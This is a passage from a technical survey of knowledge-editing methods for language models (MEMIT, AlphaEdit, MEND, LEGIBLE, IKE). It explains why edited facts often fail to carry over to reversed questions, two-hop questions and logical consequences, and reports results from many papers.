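MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would make the model produce the new answer. It then edits the layers from the lowest up, at each step dividing the remaining difference between the current and target hidden states equally among the layers not yet edited. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J got 96.7% of the edited facts right with MEMIT, compared with 21% with ROME applied one edit at a time.

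However, none of this changes which keys an edit affects most. For one edit in one layer, MEMIT's update is a scaled-down copy of ROME's. If $C_0$ is the identity in the two-dimensional example, Humphrey's key receives half of the change, the alias receives 0.4 of it (still 0.8 times as much as Humphrey's key), and the reversed question still receives none.

AlphaEdit tightens the protection of old facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that earlier methods put too much weight on making the edit succeed, so that damage to other knowledge builds up during sequential editing. Their solution is to allow only changes that have no effect on a set of preserved keys $K_0$. A matrix $\Delta$ has this property if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, since then

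$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

To find such changes, they take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that none of the preserved keys use. They collect those eigenvectors in a matrix $\hat{U}$, form the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$, and replace $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, which removes every other direction from the change. The method then minimizes

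$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

$V_1$ holds the new values. The three terms fit the new facts, keep the change small and protect earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any up to 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it only covers keys that resemble the sample.

The projection also doesn't distinguish between facts that should stay the same and facts that should change with the edit. If the 100,000 facts included one about "Watts S. Humphrey", the projection would hold that key's value almost fixed, and the alias would still return Trinity College.

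### Fine-tuning and MEND

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the new answer becomes likely, without separate steps for choosing a key and a value. A constrained variant that Meng and colleagues tested caps how far any single weight can move.

The result has more in common with ROME than one might expect. At a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is $\delta u^T$, where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. One step of size $\alpha$ therefore changes the output for another input $u'$ by

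$$-\alpha\,\delta\,(u^T u')$$

As in the two-dimensional example, an input that overlaps 0.8 with the original receives 0.8 of the change. The pattern is less clean in real fine-tuning because it sums over many tokens and takes many steps. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, even with limits on how far the weights move.

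MEND, the method they introduce, keeps the rank-one form but learns which vectors to use. A small network takes $u$ and $\delta$ and returns two new vectors, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and the edit subtracts a multiple of $\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^T$ from the weights. Working with the two vectors instead of the whole gradient is what makes this affordable, because a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries. Mitchell and colleagues train the network on sample edits, with the loss

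$$L = c\,\big[-\log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde{\theta}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the weights before and after the edit, $x'_e$ is a paraphrase of the edited question, $y'_e$ is its answer, $x_{loc}$ is a randomly chosen question, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. MEND can therefore learn to make edits that still work when the question is reworded, whereas ROME's edits do so only as a by-product of its keys.

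### What the objectives leave out

The methods differ a good deal in their mathematics but not in what they optimize for.

| Method | What it rewards | What it penalizes or rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The new answer | Nothing, or large changes to any weight |
| ROME | The new answer, after varied snippets | Changes to "[subject] is a" and to the values of other keys |
| MEMIT | The new answers, after varied snippets | Changes to the values of other keys |
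| AlphaEdit | The new values | Changes to preserved keys and earlier edits; large changes overall |
| MEND | The new answer to a paraphrase | Changes to answers on random questions |

None of the objectives in the table rewards a model for placing Humphrey in Ann Arbor, so an edit that changed his university but left the model placing him in Dublin would score perfectly on all of them.

Some of the penalties discourage correct consequences of an edit. ROME's KL term keeps the model's completion of "Pierre Curie is a" close to what it was before the edit. If an edit makes medicine his field, the completion should change from "physicist" to something like "physician", but the KL term penalizes that change. Meng and colleagues include the term to preserve the model's general understanding of the subject, which makes sense for most edits but less so for one that changes what the subject is.

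The missing term can't be the whole explanation, though. ROME's objective contains no paraphrases, yet on one test its edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to 96.4% of them. Paraphrases usually keep the subject's name, so they use nearly the same key. Whether an edit carries over to a question it wasn't trained on depends on how the model stores the two facts. Most consequences, unlike paraphrases, need a different answer from the one the edit supplies, and two-hop questions also depend on which layers handle each step.

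### The reversal curse

Failures in the reverse direction also occur in ordinary training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". Thirty of the facts always put the name first and another 30 always put the description first, each in 30 wordings. A further group appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed.

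After fine-tuning on all of this, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions as follows:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model hadn't learned the reverse even weakly. Given a description, it rated the correct name as no more probable than a random name from the training set. It didn't help to change the training settings, use Llama models, or increase the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

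Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have avoided some questions about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which were not trained to avoid such questions, showed the same pattern.

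The models could handle the logic. GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. This difference between a fact in the weights and a fact in the prompt is a large part of the case for in-context editing.

Later work suggests that the cause is how these models learn. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on a reversal task where GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. All these experiments used models that are now old, but they show that reversal failures depend on the training method, so there is no obvious reason to expect a weight edit that trains a model in one direction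 to avoid them.

### When related facts have similar keys

If edits spread through similar keys, facts with keys close to the edited one should benefit most. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested this on GPT-J with five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They took edits from RippleEdits and, for each one, built a set of related facts that should change and a set that should stay the same. They then made only the requested edit and checked both sets.

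On average, the models gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should change, but they also went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit was the worst of the five on this second measure, at 71.2%, even though it uses a projection to protect old knowledge. The projection protects a general sample from Wikipedia, while the test used facts close to the edit, such as the same person's nationality, which helps explain the result.

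Huang and colleagues then sorted the edits into three equal groups by how similar the keys of the edited and related facts were at the edited layer. Unwanted changes became more common as similarity rose, but wanted changes were most common at moderate similarity and could become less common when the keys were very close. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to related facts that need different new answers.

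The formula for ROME's update makes it plausible that an edit would carry over to an alias of the subject but not to the fact's consequences. Every nearby key receives the same vector, which favours the new object. That helps with a question that uses an alias, because the answer is still that object. But the answer to a question about the city where Humphrey studied is "Ann Arbor", and favouring "University of Michigan" more strongly doesn't produce it.

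For most of the editors, wanted changes were more common when training on each of the two facts would push the weights in similar directions. This similarity was less strongly linked to unwanted changes. When the facts that should stay the same had keys packed closely together, more of them went wrong, with no comparable gain in wanted changes.

Huang and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations because they compared naturally occurring facts and didn't alter the keys. Another limitation is that GPT-J is a small model from 2021. Still, the results make it doubtful that a better-aimed edit will spread to its consequences and nowhere else.

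Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, chooses new values for the edit and its consequences together. On RippleEdits, it improved on the best existing editors by at least 7% on each of the five measures of wanted and unwanted change, even though those editors also received the related facts as edits. Its success on the requested edits was about 3% lower than the best editor's. JNO requires a person or program to list the consequences in advance, and Huang and colleagues accept that a finite list can't guarantee the right answer for facts outside it.

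### Facts tied to the text around them

The usual way to update a model from a whole passage, such as a news article, is to train it to predict each token from the ones before it. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way tend to learn the beginning of a passage much better than the end. They tested versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, edited either by fine-tuning existing weights or by training small added matrices (LoRA and AdaLoRA). Overlap scores between the models' answers and the correct ones fell by up to 56% for facts late in the passage.

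The models had learned the later facts but could recall them only in the right context. When Zhou and colleagues put the preceding part of the passage before the question, the probability of the correct answer almost recovered, even though that text didn't contain the answer. For example, a model trained on a passage that says Messi was born on 24 June 1987 and then that he won the 2022 World Cup may need the first statement to recall the second.

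They explain this with a simplified transformer in which a prediction depends on two earlier tokens, one relevant to the fact and one irrelevant. The model combines the two into a single vector, and a gradient step associates the new answer with that vector. If the irrelevant token is missing later, the vector changes, and the model can return its old answer. In the two-dimensional example, this corresponds to storing the fact under one key and looking it up with another.

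The obvious remedies didn't work well. Training on separate sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but worsened recall of earlier ones, possibly because a sentence on its own may not show who "he" refers to. Paraphrasing the passage made recall worse throughout. Zhou and colleagues had more success with COIN, which trains the model to make similar predictions from the full passage and from only the last few tokens. COIN reduced dependence on context by 45.2% and beat the other methods they tried on multi-hop questions.

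They didn't test ROME or its relatives on this. ROME averages over random snippets to avoid the same problem. This should leave a key that depends mostly on the name, but it may not be enough. When Yan and colleagues put 512 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt, the similarity between the new key and the original fell to between 0.2 and 0.9.

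## Why the next step of reasoning misses an edited fact

To name the city where Watts Humphrey studied, a model first uses the edited fact about which university he attended, then a fact about where that university is. To answer "Which university did the author of *Managing the Software Process* attend?", it first has to work out that the author is Humphrey, then use the edited fact. An edit that works in one order often fails in the other, and the reasons differ between editing methods.

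### How a model chains two facts silently

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how models answer two-hop questions without written reasoning. They generated 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer. For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, for instance because it also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

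They then looked for the layer where each name emerged. Their tool, Patchscopes, copies a hidden state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe something. If the model then describes John Lennon, the hidden state contained information about him. Across six Llama and Pythia models, the hidden state at the end of "Imagine" revealed the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The answer emerged later, at the last token of the question. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

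So a model seems to look up the first fact in its lower layers, pass the result through attention, and look up the second fact in its upper layers. If the bridge entity emerges too late, the layers that could have looked up the second fact have already run.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. Depending on the model and the token, this corrected 32% to 66% of the failures. These figures are upper limits because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. With so many pairs to try, some successes may be luck. Biran and colleagues also expect that models have other ways of answering such questions. Still, the experiment adds no information to the model, so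 many of the failures can't be due to missing knowledge.

### Edits in early and late layers

If the two lookups happen at different depths, the depth of an edit should matter. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by using ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers. They asked 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second, with examples in the prompt to encourage direct answers. They also asked about the edited fact itself in different words.

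| Edited layers | Edited fact first: reworded question | Edited fact first: two-hop question | Edited fact second: reworded question | Edited fact second: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

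Edits to early layers did best when the edited fact came first in the reasoning, and edits to late layers did best when it came second. The question about the author of *Managing the Software Process* shows why. ROME stores the new fact at layer 5 under Humphrey's key, but the question contains only the title of his book. The model probably doesn't work out who the author is until after layer 5, so nothing matches the key at that layer.

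A late edit is better placed for this question, but in deeper layers the key depends more on how the question is worded. He and colleagues compared the keys for the same subject in original and reworded prompts, and found that their average similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. An edit at layer 20 therefore fails on most reworded questions, even without a second hop. To allow for this, they divide two-hop accuracy by accuracy on reworded questions. With the figures in the table, this gives about 5% for layer 5 and 36% for layer 20 when the edited fact comes second, a much larger difference than the raw scores show.

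No single layer suits every question, because the same fact can be the first step in one question and the second in another. He et al. therefore copied each edit into several layers. Six copies raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but all of the gain came from questions where the edited fact was second. On the CounterFact dataset, specificity (the share of related facts for which the model still prefers the true answer to the edit's new object) fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The model's writing also became very repetitive.

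The damage may explain some of the gain. When the edited fact comes second, the right answer is the new object. After six copies, the model favours that object even for most subjects the edit doesn't concern, so it could give the right answer without identifying the bridge entity. When asked directly for the bridge entity, it was right 74.9% of the time after an edit at layer 5, but only 50.1% after six copies. He and colleagues don't report how much of the 39.8% reflects real chaining.

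They did measure the opposite problem, in which the edited fact comes first and the model stops at the new object instead of continuing to the answer. They removed the new object from the model's possible answers and counted how many more questions it got right. After an edit at layer 5, the new object blocked 29.8% of the answers the model could otherwise have given. The figure was 55.8% after six copies and 3.2% in the unedited model.

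### Two places to look up the same fact

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the second lookup in more detail. At each layer of GPT-J, Zhang, Li and colleagues converted the hidden state at the question's last token into scores for possible next words, a technique called the logit lens. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity's score peaked around layers 15 to 17 and the answer's around layers 21 to 24. When a question named the subject directly, the subject's score had no such peak.

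Zhang and colleagues then suppressed the bridge entity in these hidden states. In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the right answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. Suppressing the bridge entity in the MLP outputs had a clear effect in layers 17 to 21. They concluded that a model looks up the same fact in different places depending on the question. It uses shallow MLPs at the subject's name if the question names the subject, and deeper MLPs at the end of the question if it has to work out the subject.

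Most locate-then-edit methods change only the shallow MLPs. Zhang and colleagues used one of them, PMET, to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The edited model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 2.9% when it was the second. Before the edits, the model had answered 50.6% and 41.7% of these questions correctly, respectively, with the old facts, so the second group was not much harder to begin with.

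IFMET adds a second edit in layers 16 to 20, using a prompt that describes the subject instead of naming it. If the edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain, for example, the second prompt is "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE questions with edits at the end of the chain, accuracy rose from 6.5% with PMET to 33.4% with IFMET.

IFMET's improvement over PMET depended on both editing deep layers and using two-hop prompts. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Using the two-hop prompts on shallow layers gave 15.1%, and using ordinary prompts on deep layers gave 17.7%. IFMET lowered specificity from 78.6% to 69.9%. Its training prompts also use the same relations as the test questions, so it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of chain.

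### Carrying the fact to where the model needs it

After the model looks up a fact in an MLP, attention has to carry the result to the end of the question. Each attention layer has several heads, which move information separately. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads and MLPs behind particular answers by cutting the connections between them one at a time and keeping those that affected the answer. They call the remaining network a circuit.

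One study compared ROME with fine-tuning in GPT-2, using an edit that made Intel the creator of a controller. ROME added "Intel" at the controller's name. An attention head that had carried the word "controller" to the end of the prompt now carried "Intel", which became the top candidate by layer 15. Fine-tuning the first layer made "Intel" the top candidate immediately, and it dominated everything that followed. Both edits also made the model name Intel as the creator of Windows Server.

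Another edit changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China. When asked for the currency or capital of his home country, the edited model answered "China". The head that had carried the final answer before the edit now carried "China". He and colleagues measured this same failure, in which the new object replaces the correct answer. But Yao and colleagues also found that the unedited model could still give the final answer when they deleted the part of the question describing the first hop. Some correct answers to two-hop questions may therefore involve no chaining, which is why Biran and colleagues' filtering matters.

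Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, analysed 100 two-hop questions in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10, another group of MLPs was active around layers 17 to 22, and both attention heads and MLPs were active in layers 29 to 35. For example, they compared a two-hop question about the language of the company behind the game *Crysis 2* with a question that named the company, Crytek. The model used additional components for the two-hop question, mostly in the middle and later layers. Across the 100 questions, attention heads that mainly affected the bridge entity (Crytek in the example) tended to come earlier than those that mainly affected the answer, though many affected both.

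They used these circuits to decide which parts of a model to train, and compared the results on 1,000 MQuAKE cases.

| Parts of GPT-2 Large trained | Edited fact | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| All parts | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections, as many as in the circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Training only the MLPs taught the model almost as many edited facts as training everything, but the model used those facts much less often in longer questions. This suggests that attention has to change too. The comparison somewhat favours the circuit, because Zhao and colleagues found each circuit using a prompt that chained the benchmark's own facts. Someone making a real edit wouldn't know which chains people will later ask about. The circuit's advantage over CaKE, which fine-tunes a model on practice questions about each edit, also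 shrank from 15 percentage points on GPT-2 Large to 3 on the larger GPT-J.

### The two-hop curse

All of these edits go into a model that already has a working fact in the same place. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested what happens when both facts are new. They invented 693 chains about fictional people, each naming a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine such facts.

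On the other 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they didn't. Balesni and colleagues originally called this failure the two-hop curse.

The failure is hard to explain by the order of layers alone. If training spread facts evenly through a model, about half of the chains would have their two facts in the right order by luck, and the model should get roughly half of the questions right. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near chance. This isn't a perfectly clean test, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts. Encouraging the model to form the bridge entity in a middle layer didn't help either.

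Models could combine two new facts without writing out the steps if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that learned that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. This second case is closer to an ordinary edit, where usually only one of the facts is new.

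Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning leaves a new fact in a form that the second lookup can't use. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six Qwen and Llama models unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of these facts but got only 5% to 18% of two-hop questions right. Copying the hidden state for the question's subject from one layer to another multiplied these scores by 2.2 to 6.2. As in Biran and colleagues' experiment, these gains came from the best choice of layers, so they show that the information was present but don't offer a practical fix.

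Dai and colleagues suggest that learning stops too soon because the training loss is close to zero once a model can state a fact. Further training then does little to make the fact available elsewhere. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that a model can learn the two sets of facts with unrelated internal features. In its synthetic tests, adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself allowed the model to chain the facts.

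### Knowing what to say but not what it means

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Unlike most benchmarks, it separates questions where the edited fact comes last from questions where another fact follows it. When the edited fact comes last, the answer is the new object, which fine-tuning trains the model to output. When another fact follows, the new object is only the bridge entity, and the answer comes from a fact the model learned before the edit.

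Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on edits from MQuAKE. The models could state 97% to 100% of the new facts. They correctly answered 81% to 89% of two-hop questions when the answer was the new object, but only about 30% of 213 questions where the new object was the bridge entity, which links the first fact to the second. They could recall 86% to 91% of the second facts. Before the edits, they had combined the original facts correctly in 51% to 54% of the same 213 chains. For Qwen2.5, the new object was the answer in 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases, so an overall score would hide most of the failure on bridge-entity questions.

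The wrong answers mainly repeated the edit's new object or followed from the old one. After an edit made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model gave the official language of her country as "Latvia". After another edit moved the origin of gelato from Italy to Portugal, the model gave the capital of gelato's country of origin as "Rome", which is still the capital of Italy.

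Shi then looked for the layers where the second lookup uses the bridge entity. The test question described the entity, as in "the country of citizenship of" someone. At the end of that description, Shi replaced the hidden state with the one the unedited model has at the entity's name in the sentence "This is about Japan". This failed in late layers, but in the early and middle layers it raised accuracy on the second hop from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so the replacement recovered most of the possible gain.

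Shi cut off attention to the bridge entity from a given layer onwards to find where the model stops using it. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, cutting attention from layer 24 left almost all correct answers intact, so the hidden state at the bridge entity matters only up to about that layer.

Fine-tuning moved the hidden state only slightly toward the new entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% afterwards. A model could give Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship as Latvian while its internal representation of "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" still resembled that of Russia.

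To test whether this caused the failures, Shi used models edited by fine-tuning and several related methods, and replaced only the hidden state at the bridge entity with the unedited model's state for the new entity. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% on any of the three models. This is strong evidence that the second lookup still works after fine-tuning and mainly lacks the right input, although researchers still dispute whether the failures come from the reasoning or from the way training writes the fact.

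### Training the bridge entity directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds this missing input to ordinary fine-tuning. Take a description of the new object that doesn't name it, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and let $b$ be the edited model's hidden state at the end of the description after a chosen layer $t$. The target $e$ is the unedited model's hidden state, after the same layer, at the new object's name in "This is about Latvia". The first added term is the squared distance between them, relative to the size of the target:

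$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|b - e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

The second term takes three other subjects with the same relation, such as other people with a citizenship, and penalizes changes to the matching hidden states. If $b_i$ is the edited model's hidden state for subject $i$ and $c_i$ is the unedited model's, the term is

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{\|b_i - c_i\|^2}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

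The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the edited fact and its paraphrases, and $w$ is 3. Shi sets $t$ to the layer where the model has finished using the bridge entity, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5. The edited model writes the descriptions itself, and the training contains no two-hop questions.

The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions where the new object is the bridge entity. The last column covers other subjects with the same relation and gives the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. Each cell lists results for Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Qwen3, in that order.

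| Method | Two-hop questions | Related facts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54%, 51%, 52% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30%, 30%, 30% | 42%, 26%, 33% |
| CaKE | 27%, 34%, 31% | 39%, 25%, 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53%, 46%, 48% | 98%, 99%, 93% |
| LEGIBLE | 71%, 62%, 63% | 66%, 46%, 62% |

LEGIBLE was more than twice as accurate as fine-tuning, and the model chained edited facts better than facts it had learned in training. The target was essential, because accuracy fell to 22–23% when Shi changed only the target, replacing it with the vector that makes the model output the new object. When the target was instead the model's hidden state with the new fact in its prompt, an idea related to self-distillation, accuracy was 25–32%.

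The improvement carried over to other tests. In the part of RippleEdits where the new object is the bridge entity, LEGIBLE scored 63%, 49% and 56% on the three models, compared with 26–30% for fine-tuning. On a benchmark from Balesni and colleagues that combines an invented fact with a real one, it raised Llama-3's score from 17% to 49%. The model could answer 67% of these questions when they named the real entity, so it still failed to use about a quarter of that knowledge without the name. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, LEGIBLE scored 78% and fine-tuning 38%.

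The scoring may favour models trained to give short answers, since it allowed only ten tokens and Shi notes that an unedited model often reasons aloud. A stricter score, which rejected answers that mentioned the bridge entity or the old answer, lowered all the results but left LEGIBLE ahead. Shi also used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on first-hop facts it had originally learned correctly. With examples of direct answers in the prompt and another model as judge, accuracy on the original chains rose from 54% to 67%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 46%. So LEGIBLE's advantage doesn't seem to come only from answer length.

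The training descriptions appeared word for word in about a quarter of the test questions, which could also have inflated LEGIBLE's score, but LEGIBLE did about as well on the rest.

Side effects are a more serious weakness. LEGIBLE preserved more related facts than fine-tuning did, but it still changed about a third of the correct answers on Qwen2.5 and more than half on Llama-3. Anchoring 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share preserved on a small development set from 64% to 80%. Most of the tests also gave each edit its own set of added weights. When Shi retrained 213 true facts together, accuracy on new questions about their bridge entities rose from 75% to 81%, compared with 89% when the facts were retrained one at a time. This experiment did not test thousands of sequential edits.

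### Whether order predicts which method fails

These studies suggest that edits to early layers fail mainly when the edited fact comes second, while fine-tuning fails mainly when it comes first. Shi's results allow a direct check because they include AlphaEdit, which edits early MLPs, and report a separate score for each order.

| Method and model | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
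| ROME at layer 5, GPT-J (He and colleagues) | 28% | 4% |
| PMET, GPT-J (Zhang and colleagues) | 64% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit, three models (Shi) | 30–58% | 6–12% |
| Fine-tuning, three models (Shi) | 30% | 81–89% |
| LEGIBLE, three models (Shi) | 61–80% | 73–94% |

(The fine-tuning figures in the last column include some questions where both facts were edited.)

Results from three research groups, covering three locate-then-edit methods and four models, consistently support the first half of the pattern. A plausible cause is that these methods store the fact where the model looks it up by name. When the edited fact came first, the model edited with AlphaEdit did almost as well on the 213 questions as the unedited model had with its original facts. In that case, much of the remaining failure comes from the model's ordinary difficulty with two-hop questions. The new object can still displace the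 correct answer, as it did for Thierry Mugler.

There is less evidence for the second half. On RippleEdits, Shi's fine-tuned models scored 76–80% when the new object was the answer, which agrees with the MQuAKE results, but only 25 to 40 questions tested this. The pattern appears only if fine-tuning teaches the fact thoroughly. Shi trained on seven wordings for 40 epochs. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning taught the model fewer than half of the edited facts, and the model answered only 12.6% of two-hop questions correctly overall.

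Fine-tuning's high score when the edited fact comes second may also overstate how well the model chains facts. Shi's fine-tuned models lost more than half of their correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. If a model has learned to answer "Hartford" whenever someone asks about a capital, it will get the capital of Barcelona's country right without working out that the country is Spain. A fairer test would also ask for the capital of Lyon's country, which is still Paris.

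## How in-context and retrieval-based editing supply a new fact

A weight edit has to put the new fact in the part of the network that the model uses to answer, and that part depends on the question. In-context editing avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the fact in the prompt before the question. The simplest method adds one sentence stating the fact. Others add worked examples or retrieve the relevant edit from a store of edits.

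### Putting the fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested the simplest version, a baseline they call ICE. Their prompt has the form "Imagine that [new object] would have been [phrase]", where the phrase is hand-written and expresses the subject and relation. For the Humphrey edit, the prompt would be roughly "Imagine that the University of Michigan would have been the university that Watts Humphrey attended". The test question follows, as a sentence for the model to complete. They included "Imagine that" because an invented fact can contradict what the model learned in training. They also ran ICE on GPT-3, whose weights weren't available to them.

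IKE (in-context knowledge editing) adds worked examples, called demonstrations. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) usually put 32 of them before the edit. Each demonstration concerns a different edit and contains a new fact, a prompt and the right completion. The table illustrates the three types of demonstration with an invented edit that changes Marie Curie's university from Paris to Oslo.

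| Type | New fact | Prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Marie Curie attended the University of Oslo | Marie Curie attended | University of Oslo |
| Update | Marie Curie attended the University of Oslo | The university where Marie Curie studied was | University of Oslo |
| Retain | Marie Curie attended the University of Oslo | Irène Joliot-Curie attended | University of Paris |

The demonstrations precede the actual new fact, about Humphrey, and the question. IKE chooses the demonstrations by converting the new edit and a large collection of other edits into vectors and taking those most similar to the new edit. It puts the closest match last, next to the new fact.

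Using GPT-J and the CounterFact dataset, Zheng and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it. A reworded question counts as correct if the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one. For other subjects, whose answers should stay the same, the model must assign the old object the higher probability.

| Prompt | Reworded questions | Facts that should stay the same |
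|---|---|---|
| New fact only | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE with 32 demonstrations | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| IKE without copy | 96.9% | 73.9% |
| IKE without update | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| IKE without retain | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| IKE with randomly chosen demonstrations | 95.8% | 45.0% |

Given only the new fact, the model answered most reworded questions correctly, but it also changed many answers that it shouldn't have. The demonstrations mainly help the model recognize when the new fact doesn't apply. Without the retain demonstrations, the model did worse on unrelated facts than with no demonstrations at all, presumably because every remaining demonstration repeats the new object.

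The choice of retain examples therefore matters. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an edit where IKE failed even on the direct question, probably because the edit was about a location but some of the retain examples were about languages. Using only location examples fixed the failure. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same three types of examples.

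None of the three types of demonstration shows a model how to work out a consequence. An update demonstration only rewords the edited fact, so nothing in the prompt suggests that a person's city should change along with their university. Zheng and colleagues didn't test portability, but later tests found that IKE does fairly well on it. For example, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE scored 70.8% on portability with Llama-2-7B on ZsRE. The model seems to draw the inferences without any examples.

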